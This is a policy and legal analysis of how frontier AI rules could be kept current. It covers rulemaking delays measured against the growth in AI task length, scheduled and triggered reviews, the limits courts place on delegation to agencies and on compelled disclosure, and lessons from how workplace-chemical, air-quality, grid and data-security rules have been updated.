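Even a new rule is based on old evidence. If a rule takes effect R months after the agency settles its evidence, and another rule replaces it T months after that, the evidence is R months old on the rule's first day and R + T months old on its last.

One measure of AI progress during that time is the length of the tasks that models complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that this length was doubling about every four months. Dividing the age of the evidence in months by four therefore gives roughly the number of doublings since the agency collected it.

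| Time to make the rule (R) | Time until replacement (T) | Age of the evidence | Doublings since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 24 months | 18 to 42 months | 4.5 to 10.5 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 6 to 18 months | 1.5 to 4.5 |

On the last day of a rule made under the faster schedule, its evidence is as old as the evidence for a rule made under the slower schedule is on that rule's first day. Suppose the best models could complete one-hour tasks when the agency collected its evidence. After 4.5 doublings in task length, they could complete tasks of about 23 hours, and after 10.5 doublings, tasks of about 1,450 hours, or 36 working weeks.

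Eighteen months would be quick for an important rule, and all 16 rules in GAO's sample took more than six months. At GAO's average of about four years, an agency finishing a rule in late 2026 would have started before OpenAI released GPT-4.

The doublings are only a rough guide. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks, so nobody has shown that the trend continues to 1,450 hours. The growth rate could also change. If task length doubled every seven months, the slower schedule would cover about 2.6 to 6 doublings instead of 4.5 to 10.5.

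A model that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous, either. A model that can complete a 20-hour programming task may be no better at helping someone make a biological weapon, and better safeguards can reduce the danger from a more capable model. Some rules also become outdated faster than others. A duty to keep complete logs may remain useful through ten doublings in task length, while a hacking test may become too easy after two.

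A legislature can also use the formula to decide where to save time. On the slower schedule, the evidence behind the rule is on average 30 months old while the rule is in force (R plus half of T). Replacing the rule every 12 months instead of every 24 would cut that average to 24 months. Keeping the 24-month interval but making each rule in six months would cut it to 18. Faster rulemaking would therefore help more, and developers would not have to adjust to new rules any more often.

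A statutory review cycle does not by itself determine how long a rule lasts or how old its evidence gets. Suppose each rule takes 18 months to make, and the agency must begin a review 18 months after a rule takes effect. The old rule then lasts 36 months, and its evidence is 54 months old by the end. To replace a rule every 18 months, the agency would have to start work on the next one as soon as the last one took effect. A statute meant to achieve this should set a deadline for the final decision, not just for starting the review.

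### How often should the agency reopen a rule?

Frequent revision keeps a rule closer to current evidence, but each revision takes money and staff time. The EPA spent more than $13 million on expert panels, meetings, travel and analysis for a group of seven drinking-water rules, according to GAO. The full cost was higher because that figure leaves out staff time, which the agencies in the study could not estimate for a typical rule. An AI agency would also need many of the same people both to examine developers and to write the next rule.

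Dividing the time it takes to make a rule (R) by the time between new versions (T) gives a rough measure of the agency's workload. If every rule takes 18 months to make and the agency wants a new one every 12, it will have an average of one and a half versions in preparation at any time. It will also have to begin each version before the previous one takes effect, so it cannot learn from how the previous one worked.

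Developers also need time to adjust. A company might plan a year-long training project around one containment standard and have the standard change before it finishes. It could then spend money on rebuilding test networks and rewriting documents instead of improving safeguards. It might also delay a useful investment because it expects the agency to require something different next year. A transition period can reduce these problems, but it isn't appropriate if the old method has become unsafe.

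Infrequent review avoids much of that expense, but it leaves errors in place for longer. It can also make each review a larger political fight, because companies and campaigners know they may not get another chance for years. A long interval between reviews is also more likely to span a change of president. GAO notes that since 1981, each time the White House has changed parties, the new administration has recommended delaying rules from the end of the previous one.

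Different duties should therefore have different review intervals. The list of accepted hacking tests might need a review every six months, since tests can stop being useful that quickly. The agency could review safeguard standards every 18 or 24 months. Recordkeeping duties could stay the same for several years unless examiners found a gap. Congress could allow a short procedure for updating the list of tests and require ordinary rulemaking for changes to the standards, which would save agency time without letting officials rewrite a central duty in a few weeks.

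### Fixed dates or triggers?

An agency can review its rules on fixed dates, or when something happens that suggests they are out of date. Fixed dates let everyone plan, and they don't depend on officials noticing a problem. But an agency that reviews only on fixed dates can be very slow to respond to an incident. If it took 18 months to make a rule, issued rules 24 months apart, and had settled its evidence for the next rule the day before the July 2026 breach, the first rule to take account of the breach would arrive 42 months later, in January 2030.

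If the breach itself triggered a review, an ordinary rulemaking could finish in January 2028. A six-month procedure could finish in January 2027, and an interim final rule could come even sooner. The agency would not have to wait for the next review cycle, but it would still need a fast procedure to avoid the extra year that ordinary rulemaking takes. In the meantime, an emergency order can stop one dangerous activity without changing the standard for everyone else.

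An incident trigger might cover any case in which an agent under test reaches an outside system, even if it causes no damage. That would be broader than California's proposed review after each emergency shutdown order. But a very broad trigger could overwhelm the agency with minor reports. It could also lead officials to write detailed rules against the last accident and neglect kinds that have not happened yet.

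A capability trigger can start a review before anyone is harmed. For example, the agency might have to review a hacking test within 30 days when models from two developers score above 90%. The trigger would only start the review, not change the rule, because the high scores might come from leaked answers. CAISI or another independent laboratory should run the test, so that no developer can delay the review by testing its own models weakly.

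Triggered reviews work best alongside scheduled ones. Some safeguards lose their value gradually, without a serious incident or a sudden jump in scores, and a scheduled review gives the agency a chance to notice. After a triggered review, the agency could push back the next scheduled review, but it should do so only for the part of the rule it examined. Otherwise, a series of small hacking incidents could keep postponing the review of biological safeguards.

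## How much may a legislature lawfully leave to the agency?

An agency can follow every step of rulemaking and still lose in court if Congress did not give it the power to make the rule, or could not constitutionally have done so. Suppose a federal statute states only that "the Commerce Department shall update the safety duties of frontier developers to reflect best practices." The department then forbids the release of any model that can take over a defended company network without human help, and a developer whose new model has that ability sues.

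The developer would probably fail to show that Congress gave away too much of its own power, but it would have a much better chance of showing that Congress never gave the department power to forbid a release.

### The limit on giving away legislative power

The Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not give that power to anyone else. It may leave an agency discretion in carrying out a law if the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down delegations for lacking such a principle only twice, both times in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of petroleum products without saying when he should, and the other let him approve codes of conduct for industries across the economy.

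The latest major test was *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone and internet carriers to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The statute sets no cap on the amount, which must only be "sufficient". It describes the subsidized service as "an evolving level" that the FCC must redefine periodically as technology advances. The challengers said this let the FCC rewrite its own powers.

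Six of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for them that if Congress had defined the service as a landline in every home, the program would have become obsolete long ago. The services could change because the FCC still had to apply the same criteria, funding only those that were essential, affordable and already in wide use. Congress can therefore tell an agency to keep revising AI developers' duties, as long as the statute fixes the purpose and the criteria.

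"Best practices" is vaguer than the FCC's criteria because it doesn't specify which risks matter or whose practices count. The Court also expects more guidance when an agency's power could affect the whole economy. But it reads such phrases in context and has upheld laws that required agencies to act in the "public interest" or to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health". The Court would probably uphold the phrase if the rest of the statute listed the dangers and stated the law's purpose.

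The model clause's phrase "adequate to protect the public" resembles the air-quality wording, but it may limit the agency more than ARI intends. The Supreme Court read "sufficient" as setting a maximum as well as a minimum. Someone who asks for sufficient food for five people does not expect vastly more than five people can eat. A developer could argue that an "adequate" standard likewise may not demand far more than the danger requires.

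ARI's proposed power to add new risks is also more open to legal challenge than it looks. The Court accepted the FCC's power to add principles to those in its statute because the additions can only restrict the FCC further. An agency that added a sixth area of AI risk would instead enlarge its own power. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the agency add only risks that threaten harm on the same scale as those already listed.

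### Powers that courts expect Congress to name

The developer's best argument comes from *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA issued a rule that counted moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power as part of that system. The Court rejected the rule under the major questions doctrine, which requires "clear congressional authorization" before an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* explains that this doctrine affects how judges read a statute, not whether the statute is constitutional.

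"Best practices" has much the same weakness as "best system". A practice is ordinarily a way of doing something, such as testing a model or guarding its weights. Keeping a leading company's main product off the market is a different kind of power, and a court would probably consider it economically significant. In her *West Virginia* dissent, Kagan argued that Congress had written broadly because it knew that scientific developments would otherwise make the act obsolete. Critics of the doctrine similarly argue that Congress cannot clearly authorize a response to a danger from new technology that it has not foreseen.

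A tariff case shows how the justices now divide over the major questions doctrine. On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, six justices held that the president's emergency power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them. Only three of the six relied on the doctrine, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Kagan and two others reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

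The developer could use both lines of reasoning to argue that a power to "update" duties does not include a power to forbid releases. But the comparison is limited because regulators seldom tax, while product regulators often keep unsafe products off the market. Justices who do not accept the major questions doctrine might therefore treat the AI rule as ordinary safety regulation.

The department might reply that AI-enabled hacking is a matter of national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in the FCC case that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine in that field. But in the tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues refused to exempt emergencies or foreign affairs from the doctrine, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) reports. Three votes are too few to set a precedent, so Congress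 could not safely rely on either view.

### Who decides what the statute means

Until 2024, the department could have asked the court to defer to its reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, called *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with an energy law that covered "small electric motors". In 2010 the Energy Department applied it to motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. A federal court found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's definition. Today the court would choose whichever definition better fits the statute.

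*Loper Bright* left agencies with the discretion that Congress gives them. When the best reading of a statute is that it delegates discretion, judges must respect that choice while "fixing the boundaries of the delegated authority" (as reprinted in National Review). They must also check that the agency has reasoned properly within those boundaries.

In the hypothetical case, a court would probably let the department choose between two good ways of testing a model, because Congress told the department to judge which practice is best. But the court would decide for itself whether "safety duties" include a duty not to release the model at all.

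Under the same passage, judges may still learn from an agency's interpretation, and they find it especially useful if the agency adopted it when the law was new and has kept to it since. An agency that reinterprets "frontier model" every 18 months would lack that consistency. It would be safer for Congress to expressly authorize the agency to redefine the term. That power should cover the choice of measure as well as the number, or the definition could fail as the supercomputer limits did.

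### Standards written by private bodies

An agency that must identify "best practices" may want to leave that to the industry. Suppose the department ordered every developer to follow whatever testing code a group of the largest developers next adopted. In 1936, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. A small developer bound by its rivals' code could challenge the order on similar grounds.

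Four years later, the Court upheld a different coal law. Under it, boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices, and an agency could approve, reject or change them. The FCC program follows this pattern. A nonprofit owned by an association of carriers estimates the program's costs, and the commission decides. The challengers called the FCC's approval a rubber stamp. The Supreme Court answered that how often the agency agreed did not matter, provided that nothing took effect without its approval.

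An AI agency could therefore lawfully adopt nearly everything an industry body recommended. That might be a poor way to protect the public, but it would not be unconstitutional private rulemaking.

The toy-safety law is a legally riskier model for AI tests because it lets a private body's revision take effect by default. The FCC's charge also takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days, but by then the FCC has already reviewed the figures and published the charge. Congress could avoid the added risk by requiring the AI agency to approve each new edition, perhaps through a very short procedure.

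Similar limits would apply to independent verification organizations. A verifier is giving advice if it tests a model against a government standard and reports the score, but it would be much closer to governing if it could block the model's release on its own authority. Congress could let developers ask the agency to reconsider a verifier's finding from scratch, as people affected by decisions of the FCC's private administrator can.

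A lower court had struck down the FCC program because it combined broad agency discretion with a role for a private body. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning too. An AI law would not fail merely for combining the two.

### The agency's reasons

Even if Congress clearly let the department forbid releases, a court could set aside this rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. Judges would ask whether the department had considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice, but they would not run hacking tests themselves. *Loper Bright* left in place the act's deferential review of agencies' policy choices and factual findings, according to the official summary of the Supreme Court decision.

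A poorly chosen number would be the hardest to defend under this review. If the department based its ban on METR's time horizon, it would have to justify how it scored cheating, and the developer could cite METR's own doubts about its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evidence that CAISI and an outside laboratory had repeated the test would help the department defend its number. The department should also explain why it forbade release instead of requiring stronger safeguards or limiting access to trusted users.

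In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency that changes a policy must normally acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. An agency regulating AI could therefore replace a hacking test without first proving that the old one was a mistake.

An agency must also give reasons for weakening a rule. In 1983 the Court rejected the repeal of a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The car-safety agency had doubts about the seat belts but had not explained why it did not require airbags alone. An AI agency that dropped a safeguard without considering an obvious alternative could lose for the same reason, even if its statute did not forbid weakening the rules.

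### Making developers publish safety information

After losing the case over its ban, the department might instead require developers to publish their test results. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it, and it applies to the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A broad ruling against compelled disclosure would therefore threaten much of existing American law on frontier AI.

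The main court test so far concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued, claiming that the law forced it to speak and to give up trade secrets. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to have a substantial interest and a reasonably close fit between that interest and the law. The speech claim came closest to succeeding. The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough.

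xAI appealed. In July the Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, urged the appeals court to side with California. Its brief, described in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, argues that governments should have substantial freedom to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

In a challenge to a safety-framework law, a court might protect the company judgments about catastrophic risk that a framework contains more strongly than a list of datasets. But preventing mass casualties is a weightier interest than explaining training data. New York's law also lets developers redact what they publish, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes.

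In April 2026 xAI also sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. One of its complaints was that the law is unconstitutionally vague because it left key terms for the state's attorney general to define later (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). A legislature can weaken this objection by delaying penalties until the agency has issued its definitions.

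The federal government may also bring challenges. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds.

An agency can lower the risk of a compelled-speech challenge by requiring companies to disclose facts. In November 2026 the trade group NetChoice challenged a New York law requiring mental health warnings on social media, saying it forced companies "to speak the state's preferred message" (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). A duty to publish a model's score on a hacking test would be easier to defend than a duty to label the model a danger to society. Confidential reports to the agency would also protect trade secrets better than publication, though outside researchers could not check them.

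The First Amendment could also affect the release ban. In Colorado, xAI argued that rules on how it trains its chatbot and what the chatbot says interfere with its speech. A limit on a model's ability to break into networks has little to do with any message, but a limit on harmful manipulation would be harder to defend if officials applied it to political persuasion.

### Wording that would survive better

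Dorsey & Whitney's *Feb 20 Supreme Court Update* reports that, in the tariff case, the Court said Congress would have granted so large a power "clearly and with careful constraints". Drafters need both clear words, to answer the claim that Congress never gave the power, and constraints, to answer the claim that it gave too much.

| Part of the grant | Risky wording | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
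| Power | "update safety duties" | "require tests and safeguards, and prohibit a model's release until its developer meets the standard" |
| Risks | "safety" | the listed risks, with a minimum scale of harm for any addition |
| Definitions | "frontier model", left undefined | "as the department defines by rule, using training compute, capabilities or both" |
| Factors | "best practices" | government tests, independent research, developers' practice, cost and less restrictive safeguards |
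| Outer limits | none | a restriction no broader or longer than the danger requires, and never based on a lawful viewpoint |
| Private standards | "the current industry code" | "an edition that the department has reviewed and adopted" |

The model clause itself would need the first change. It lets the agency set standards for how developers "test for and control" risks, and a developer could argue that this wording does not cover keeping a model off the market.

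Drafters should also explain how the agency should use the listed factors. In the FCC's statute, Congress wrote that the agency "shall consider" several criteria. The Supreme Court treated each one as a condition that a service must meet, because the criteria were part of the definition of the service. If an AI agency had to satisfy every factor, it might be unable to require a new safeguard until developers were already using it. Congress could state that the agency may weigh the factors and that none is decisive.

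### How much doubt remains

*Legal Considerations* concludes that Congress can protect an agency's definitions by clearly authorizing the agency to make and update them. Clear drafting helps under both *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine because both depend on what the statute says. A court could still strike down a clear statute under the nondelegation doctrine, but in 2025 six justices upheld a law with an "evolving" standard.

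Others expect courts to keep reading broad grants of authority narrowly. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) treats how judges should police grants of discretion after *Loper Bright* as an open question. Justices Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented in the FCC case. In an earlier dissent, Gorsuch would have required Congress to make "all the relevant policy decisions" and leave agencies only the details. Under that test, Congress itself might have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to release, and the agency could decide only which models have them. Two more justices would have to agree for this to become law. Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but has separate doubts about delegating to agencies whose heads the president cannot freely remove. Those doubts would not affect the Commerce Department.

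The first view is more convincing for powers that Congress can foresee and name. If the statute expressly allowed the department to prohibit the release of models with dangerous hacking ability, the developer would lose its best argument, though it could still challenge the evidence.

The second view is stronger when a new danger appears years later. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency define frontier models by "technical conditions" and update those conditions. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of AI that needs little training. A sceptical court might find that Congress had not clearly approved this expansion, despite the express power to update. Agencies know they can no longer count on judges' deference, and according to the paper, some will probably regulate more cautiously to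 avoid being sued. A standard could therefore stay out of date even if nobody challenged it.

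## How has periodic updating worked in other industries?

Most American limits on chemicals in workplace air date from 1971 and are outdated, although Congress expected regulators to keep improving them. Regulators of air quality, the electric grid and financial data have updated their rules more successfully, but often late.

| Field | Who revises the rules | Review the law requires | What happened |
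|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace chemicals | OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency | None | A court struck down the one large update |
| Air quality | Environmental Protection Agency | Every five years | Most reviews came late, but some changed the rules greatly |
| Electric grid | An industry-run body, with a federal commission's approval | None | Major security revisions took from eight months to nearly six years to win approval |
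| Financial data security | Federal Trade Commission | None | The first full rewrite came 19 years after the original rule |

### Workplace chemicals

When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) started work in 1971, it had a temporary power to adopt existing standards without public comment. It used the power to set about 400 limits on how much of a chemical workplace air may contain, based on a list that a professional body had published in 1968. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), Congress considered it essential that such standards be "constantly improved and replaced", but the law set no schedule for reviewing the limits.

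Changing an OSHA limit is much harder than adopting the first one was. Since a 1980 Supreme Court decision about benzene, OSHA has had to show that workers face a significant risk at the existing limit. It must also show that companies have or could develop the technology to meet the new limit, and that the cost would not threaten their industry. Courts require "substantial evidence" for these findings, which is generally a stricter test than other agencies face.

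In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up by issuing a single rule that tightened the exposure limits for 212 chemicals and set limits for 164 more. It discussed over 2,000 studies, surveyed 5,700 firms and estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year. But it did not calculate the risk from each chemical, which it would have done in a rule about one substance.

Companies and unions challenged only 23 of the rule's 428 limits. Some companies complained that OSHA had bundled too many chemicals together, while unions thought several limits were too weak. In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all 428. It held that OSHA had not shown how serious the risk from each chemical was, or that each affected industry could meet the new limits. The limits stayed in force while the government considered an appeal, according to OSHA (1993), but the agency then went back to the old limits.

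OSHA finished the 1989 update in 15 months, the fastest of the 58 significant standards it completed between 1981 and 2010, according to the timelines in GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). OSHA saved time by doing less analysis of each chemical, which is also why the court rejected the rule.

OSHA tried a more careful approach in 1995. It identified 60 priority chemicals, narrowed the list to 20, and studied seven in detail for several years, but issued no new limits. Exposure to some of the seven had already fallen, and the agency would have needed substantial resources to finish analysing others. By 2014, 95% of its exposure limits had not changed since 1971 (Claims Journal, 2014).

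GAO found that the 58 OSHA standards took an average of 93 months (nearly eight years) from the first public sign of work to the final rule. The slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years. Congress or the courts had set time limits for nine of the standards, and those averaged 55 months, compared with about 100 for the rest. The time limits may not explain the whole difference, because Congress also excused OSHA from some procedures for at least three of the nine.

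Changes in OSHA's priorities also caused delay. In the late 1990s, nearly 50 of its standards staff worked on one rule about repetitive strain and similar injuries, when a team of five was typical. This held up work on other rules, and Congress then cancelled the injury rule.

Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee in 2012 gave an example of the harm delay can do. Federal accident investigators had asked OSHA for a rule on explosive dust, and two years later sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. Even if OSHA had started on the rule immediately, at its average pace it would have finished almost six years after the explosion.

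OSHA can issue emergency standards without the usual procedure, but it has to prove that workers face "grave danger". It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked five of them in whole or in part. In the 1983 case, OSHA estimated that six months of a tighter asbestos limit would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths, but the court found the estimate too uncertain. OSHA issued no more emergency standards until the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked one that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested.

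### Air quality

The Clean Air Act gives the EPA the schedule that OSHA lacks. The EPA sets national limits for six common pollutants. Congress amended the act in 1977 to require the EPA to review each limit every five years and revise it if appropriate. Private groups can sue if the agency misses the deadline. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets these limits, so it doesn't have to prove that each industry can afford them.

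In each review, EPA researchers summarize the evidence on a pollutant and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary. Other officials then decide whether to recommend a new limit. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) describe in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* how these reviews changed what the EPA measured as well as how much it allowed. The agency first limited the total weight of soot and dust in the air. When studies linked smaller particles most strongly to illness, it switched to limiting particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5.

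The EPA "has rarely met the statutory schedule", according to E&E News' *Pruitt goal for reg reviews a bridge too far for EPA*. *NAAQS* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes where the reviews stood in April 2026. Each due date below is five years after the last review.

| Pollutant | Year of current limit | Last review | Next review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 1971 | 2011, no change | 2016 |
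| Lead | 2008 | 2016, no change | 2021 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 2010 | 2018, no change | 2023 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2010 | 2019, no change | 2024 |
| Ozone | 2015 | 2020, no change | 2025 |
| Fine particles | 2024 | 2024, tightened | 2029 |

Five of the six reviews were overdue by then. A "no change" entry can be the right result, since a review may find that the old limit still protects people. But carbon monoxide went 17 years between its last two reviews, and during that time nobody could be sure that its limit was still protective.

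Lawsuits have forced the EPA to finish reviews. By 1994 it had gone almost 12 years without reviewing the scientific criteria for particles, and it proposed to finish a review in December 1998. A judge ordered it to finish by January 1997, finding that the agency had "nullified" the schedule Congress set (ELR's *American Lung Ass'n v. Browner* (1994)). After a short extension, the EPA adopted its first limits for particles under 2.5 micrometres in July 1997.

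Other lawsuits led to decisions that left the limits unchanged. A ruling published by ELR shows that the EPA did not dispute missing its deadline for carbon monoxide, and that the groups suing it won without a trial. The EPA kept the 1971 limit. In 2017 the agency agreed to a court-approved timetable for nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide, and it kept those limits too. Yeatman (2014), a critic of the system, calls the EPA's compliance woeful and argues that deadlines and private lawsuits do not work as Congress intended.

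The EPA can move faster when its leaders want a review. In 2018 it planned to finish reviews of its ozone and particle limits by the end of 2020, as Akin Gump's *EPA Memo Outlines Plan for Altering Review Process of Existing Air Quality* reported. It met that target and left both limits unchanged. Critics suspected that it wanted to finish before the end of President Trump's first term.

By April 2026, nobody had sued over the five overdue reviews. The law firm Jenner & Block explains that environmental groups held off because they expected to dislike the results. A right to sue therefore enforces a review cycle only when someone who can afford to sue also trusts the agency enough to want its decision.

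The limit on fine particles is in doubt as well. In 2024 the EPA cut it from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. In November 2025 the agency, under new leadership, asked a court to cancel the change, saying it had tightened the limit without the full review the law requires (Mitchell Williams). As with OSHA's 1989 rule, the alleged shortcut gave opponents a legal argument.

### The electric grid

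In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The industry's reliability standards were voluntary at the time. Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made the standards binding but left a nonprofit, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to draft them.

Teams of industry experts draft each standard. It normally needs a two-thirds vote from a ballot pool in which utilities, power producers, large customers and other groups have weighted votes. NERC's board then sends it to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which can approve it or send it back. FERC can order NERC to address a problem but cannot write the standard itself, and it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise.

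The law sets no review cycle. The time between a FERC order and a binding standard has varied widely, as three security changes show.

| Change | FERC's order | FERC's approval | Companies had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader cybersecurity standards (version 5) | January 2008 | November 2013 | July 2016 |
| Physical protection of key substations | March 2014 | November 2014 | October 2015 |
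| Security of suppliers' equipment and software | July 2016 | October 2018 | October 2020 |

After gunmen damaged a California substation in April 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical protection, and NERC met the deadline. Industry can therefore draft standards quickly if the task is narrow and the regulator sets a deadline. The cybersecurity revision covered much more, and NERC produced several interim versions of it.

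Critics object that the companies write the standards. The first cybersecurity standards let each company decide which of its assets were critical, and most of the requirements applied only to computer systems that those assets depended on. In April 2009, NERC's security chief, Michael Assante, told the industry that only 29% of power producers had reported at least one critical asset. NERC later replaced the companies' judgment with fixed criteria for identifying critical assets.

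FERC officials also told Congress that the process was too slow and too public for urgent cyber threats. In December 2015 Congress gave the Energy Secretary a separate power to issue emergency orders that last up to 15 days and can be extended.

The industry's preference for voluntary measures can be dangerous. After cold weather caused blackouts in Texas and the Southwest in February 2011, federal and NERC staff recommended better winter preparation, and NERC issued a voluntary guideline. In February 2021, another freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million people in Texas, and at least 210 people died. That August, FERC approved the first mandatory standards for preparing power plants for cold weather. An earlier standard might not have prevented the disaster, but many plants failed because equipment froze, as it had in 2011.

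NERC's board can use a special procedure when industry voters will not pass a standard that FERC has ordered. It did so in August 2024 for a standard on solar, wind and battery plants, and the voters then approved a revised version.

### Financial data security

In 1999 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other regulators to set standards for how financial companies protect customers' information. The FTC's Safeguards Rule, adopted in 2002, applies to businesses that banking regulators do not supervise, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans. It required each company to have a written security program suited to its size and the sensitivity of its data. Companies had to assess their own risks, choose safeguards, test them and adjust them when circumstances changed.

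A company's duties could therefore become stricter while the rule stayed the same, but the rule gave little guidance on which safeguards were good enough. The FTC asked for comments in 2016 as part of its regular review of old rules. It proposed specific requirements in 2019 and adopted them in October 2021, by three votes to two. Companies now have to:

- encrypt customer information
- use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password
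- monitor their systems continuously, or test them for weaknesses at set intervals
- put a qualified person in charge of security

The commission cited the harm from data breaches and the need for clearer guidance. It based much of its proposal on cybersecurity rules that New York's financial regulator had adopted in 2017. It also kept the duty to assess risk, so a company that follows the list still cannot ignore a danger the list leaves out.

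The two dissenting commissioners, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, saw no evidence that the flexible rule had failed. They argued that detailed requirements would burden smaller companies and might draw money away from more useful protection. A car dealers' association estimated the cost at almost $300,000 per dealership in the first year and about $277,000 a year after that. The FTC considered such estimates too high, but it exempted companies with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers from some of the requirements.

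The FTC then delayed several requirements by six months, to June 2023, partly because companies could not find enough qualified security staff. The whole update took nearly seven years from the first request for comments.

### How rare is planned updating?

Researchers use the term "planned adaptive regulation", or "planned adaptation", for rules that a government plans from the start to revise as evidence improves. McCray and colleagues set two conditions. The government must commit in advance to reconsider the rule from scratch, and it must make a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

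A search for American examples, mostly in health, safety and the environment, found 32 initiatives that claimed to review existing rules. Only five met both conditions: the EPA's air quality reviews, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

More than half of the 32 had either never started, as far as the researchers could confirm, or changed nothing of substance. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some of the others changed rules without gathering new evidence, while others gathered evidence but left the rules unchanged. The federal car-safety agency, for instance, published studies of how well its past rules had worked, but staff knew of no case where it had used those studies to revise a rule.

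The survey was informal and covered only the United States, and its authors expected that a more thorough search might find more examples. It shows that planned adaptation is unusual, but not whether it works better than ordinary regulation, because it doesn't compare their results.

In the main cases, someone outside the agency imposed periodic updating. McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons agencies resist it. A rule that may soon change is harder to enforce, reversing a decision can make the agency look weak, and reviewing old rules takes money from writing new ones. Companies may prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that keeps changing. Campaigners may fear having to win the same argument repeatedly against richer opponents.

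All five programs separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration regulates. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after a dispute over cargo doors that had failed on DC-10 aircraft. The board has issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all kinds of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80% of them. This system does not need a fixed review cycle, because accidents and near misses prompt the reviews.

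A scheduled review can also encourage research. When scientists know that the EPA will reopen a limit, they and their funders have a reason to study the gaps in the evidence. Congress gave the EPA more money for particle research than the agency had requested, and a ten-year program aimed its studies at the coming reviews. In nutrition, uncertain funding made reviews less regular. Experts reviewed the human nutrition standards about every five years until the main funder stopped paying for the program in the 1990s. After that, they reviewed them only when several sponsors could agree to share the cost.

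Interest in periodic updating has spread beyond the United States. IRGC (2018), an international council on managing risks, reported on a conference that compared air quality, medicines, fuel economy and other fields. At the conference, Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, listed Dutch dikes and Japanese earthquake codes among the good examples, and American policy on trans fats among the cautionary ones. Craig and Ruhl (2014) think that American procedure hinders periodic updating. They drafted a model law that would create a special procedure for decisions an agency expects to keep adjusting.

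### What carries over to frontier AI?

The EPA looks like a natural but imperfect precedent. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scored federal agencies on features that might matter for regulating advanced AI, such as staff expertise, large fines against powerful companies and attention to uncertainty. The EPA scored about twice as high as the next agency, but the scores do not measure how well an agency updates its rules. Studies of air pollution also build on each other, because the particles that harmed people's lungs in 1997 still harm them, while a study of one AI model may have little bearing on a model released a year later.

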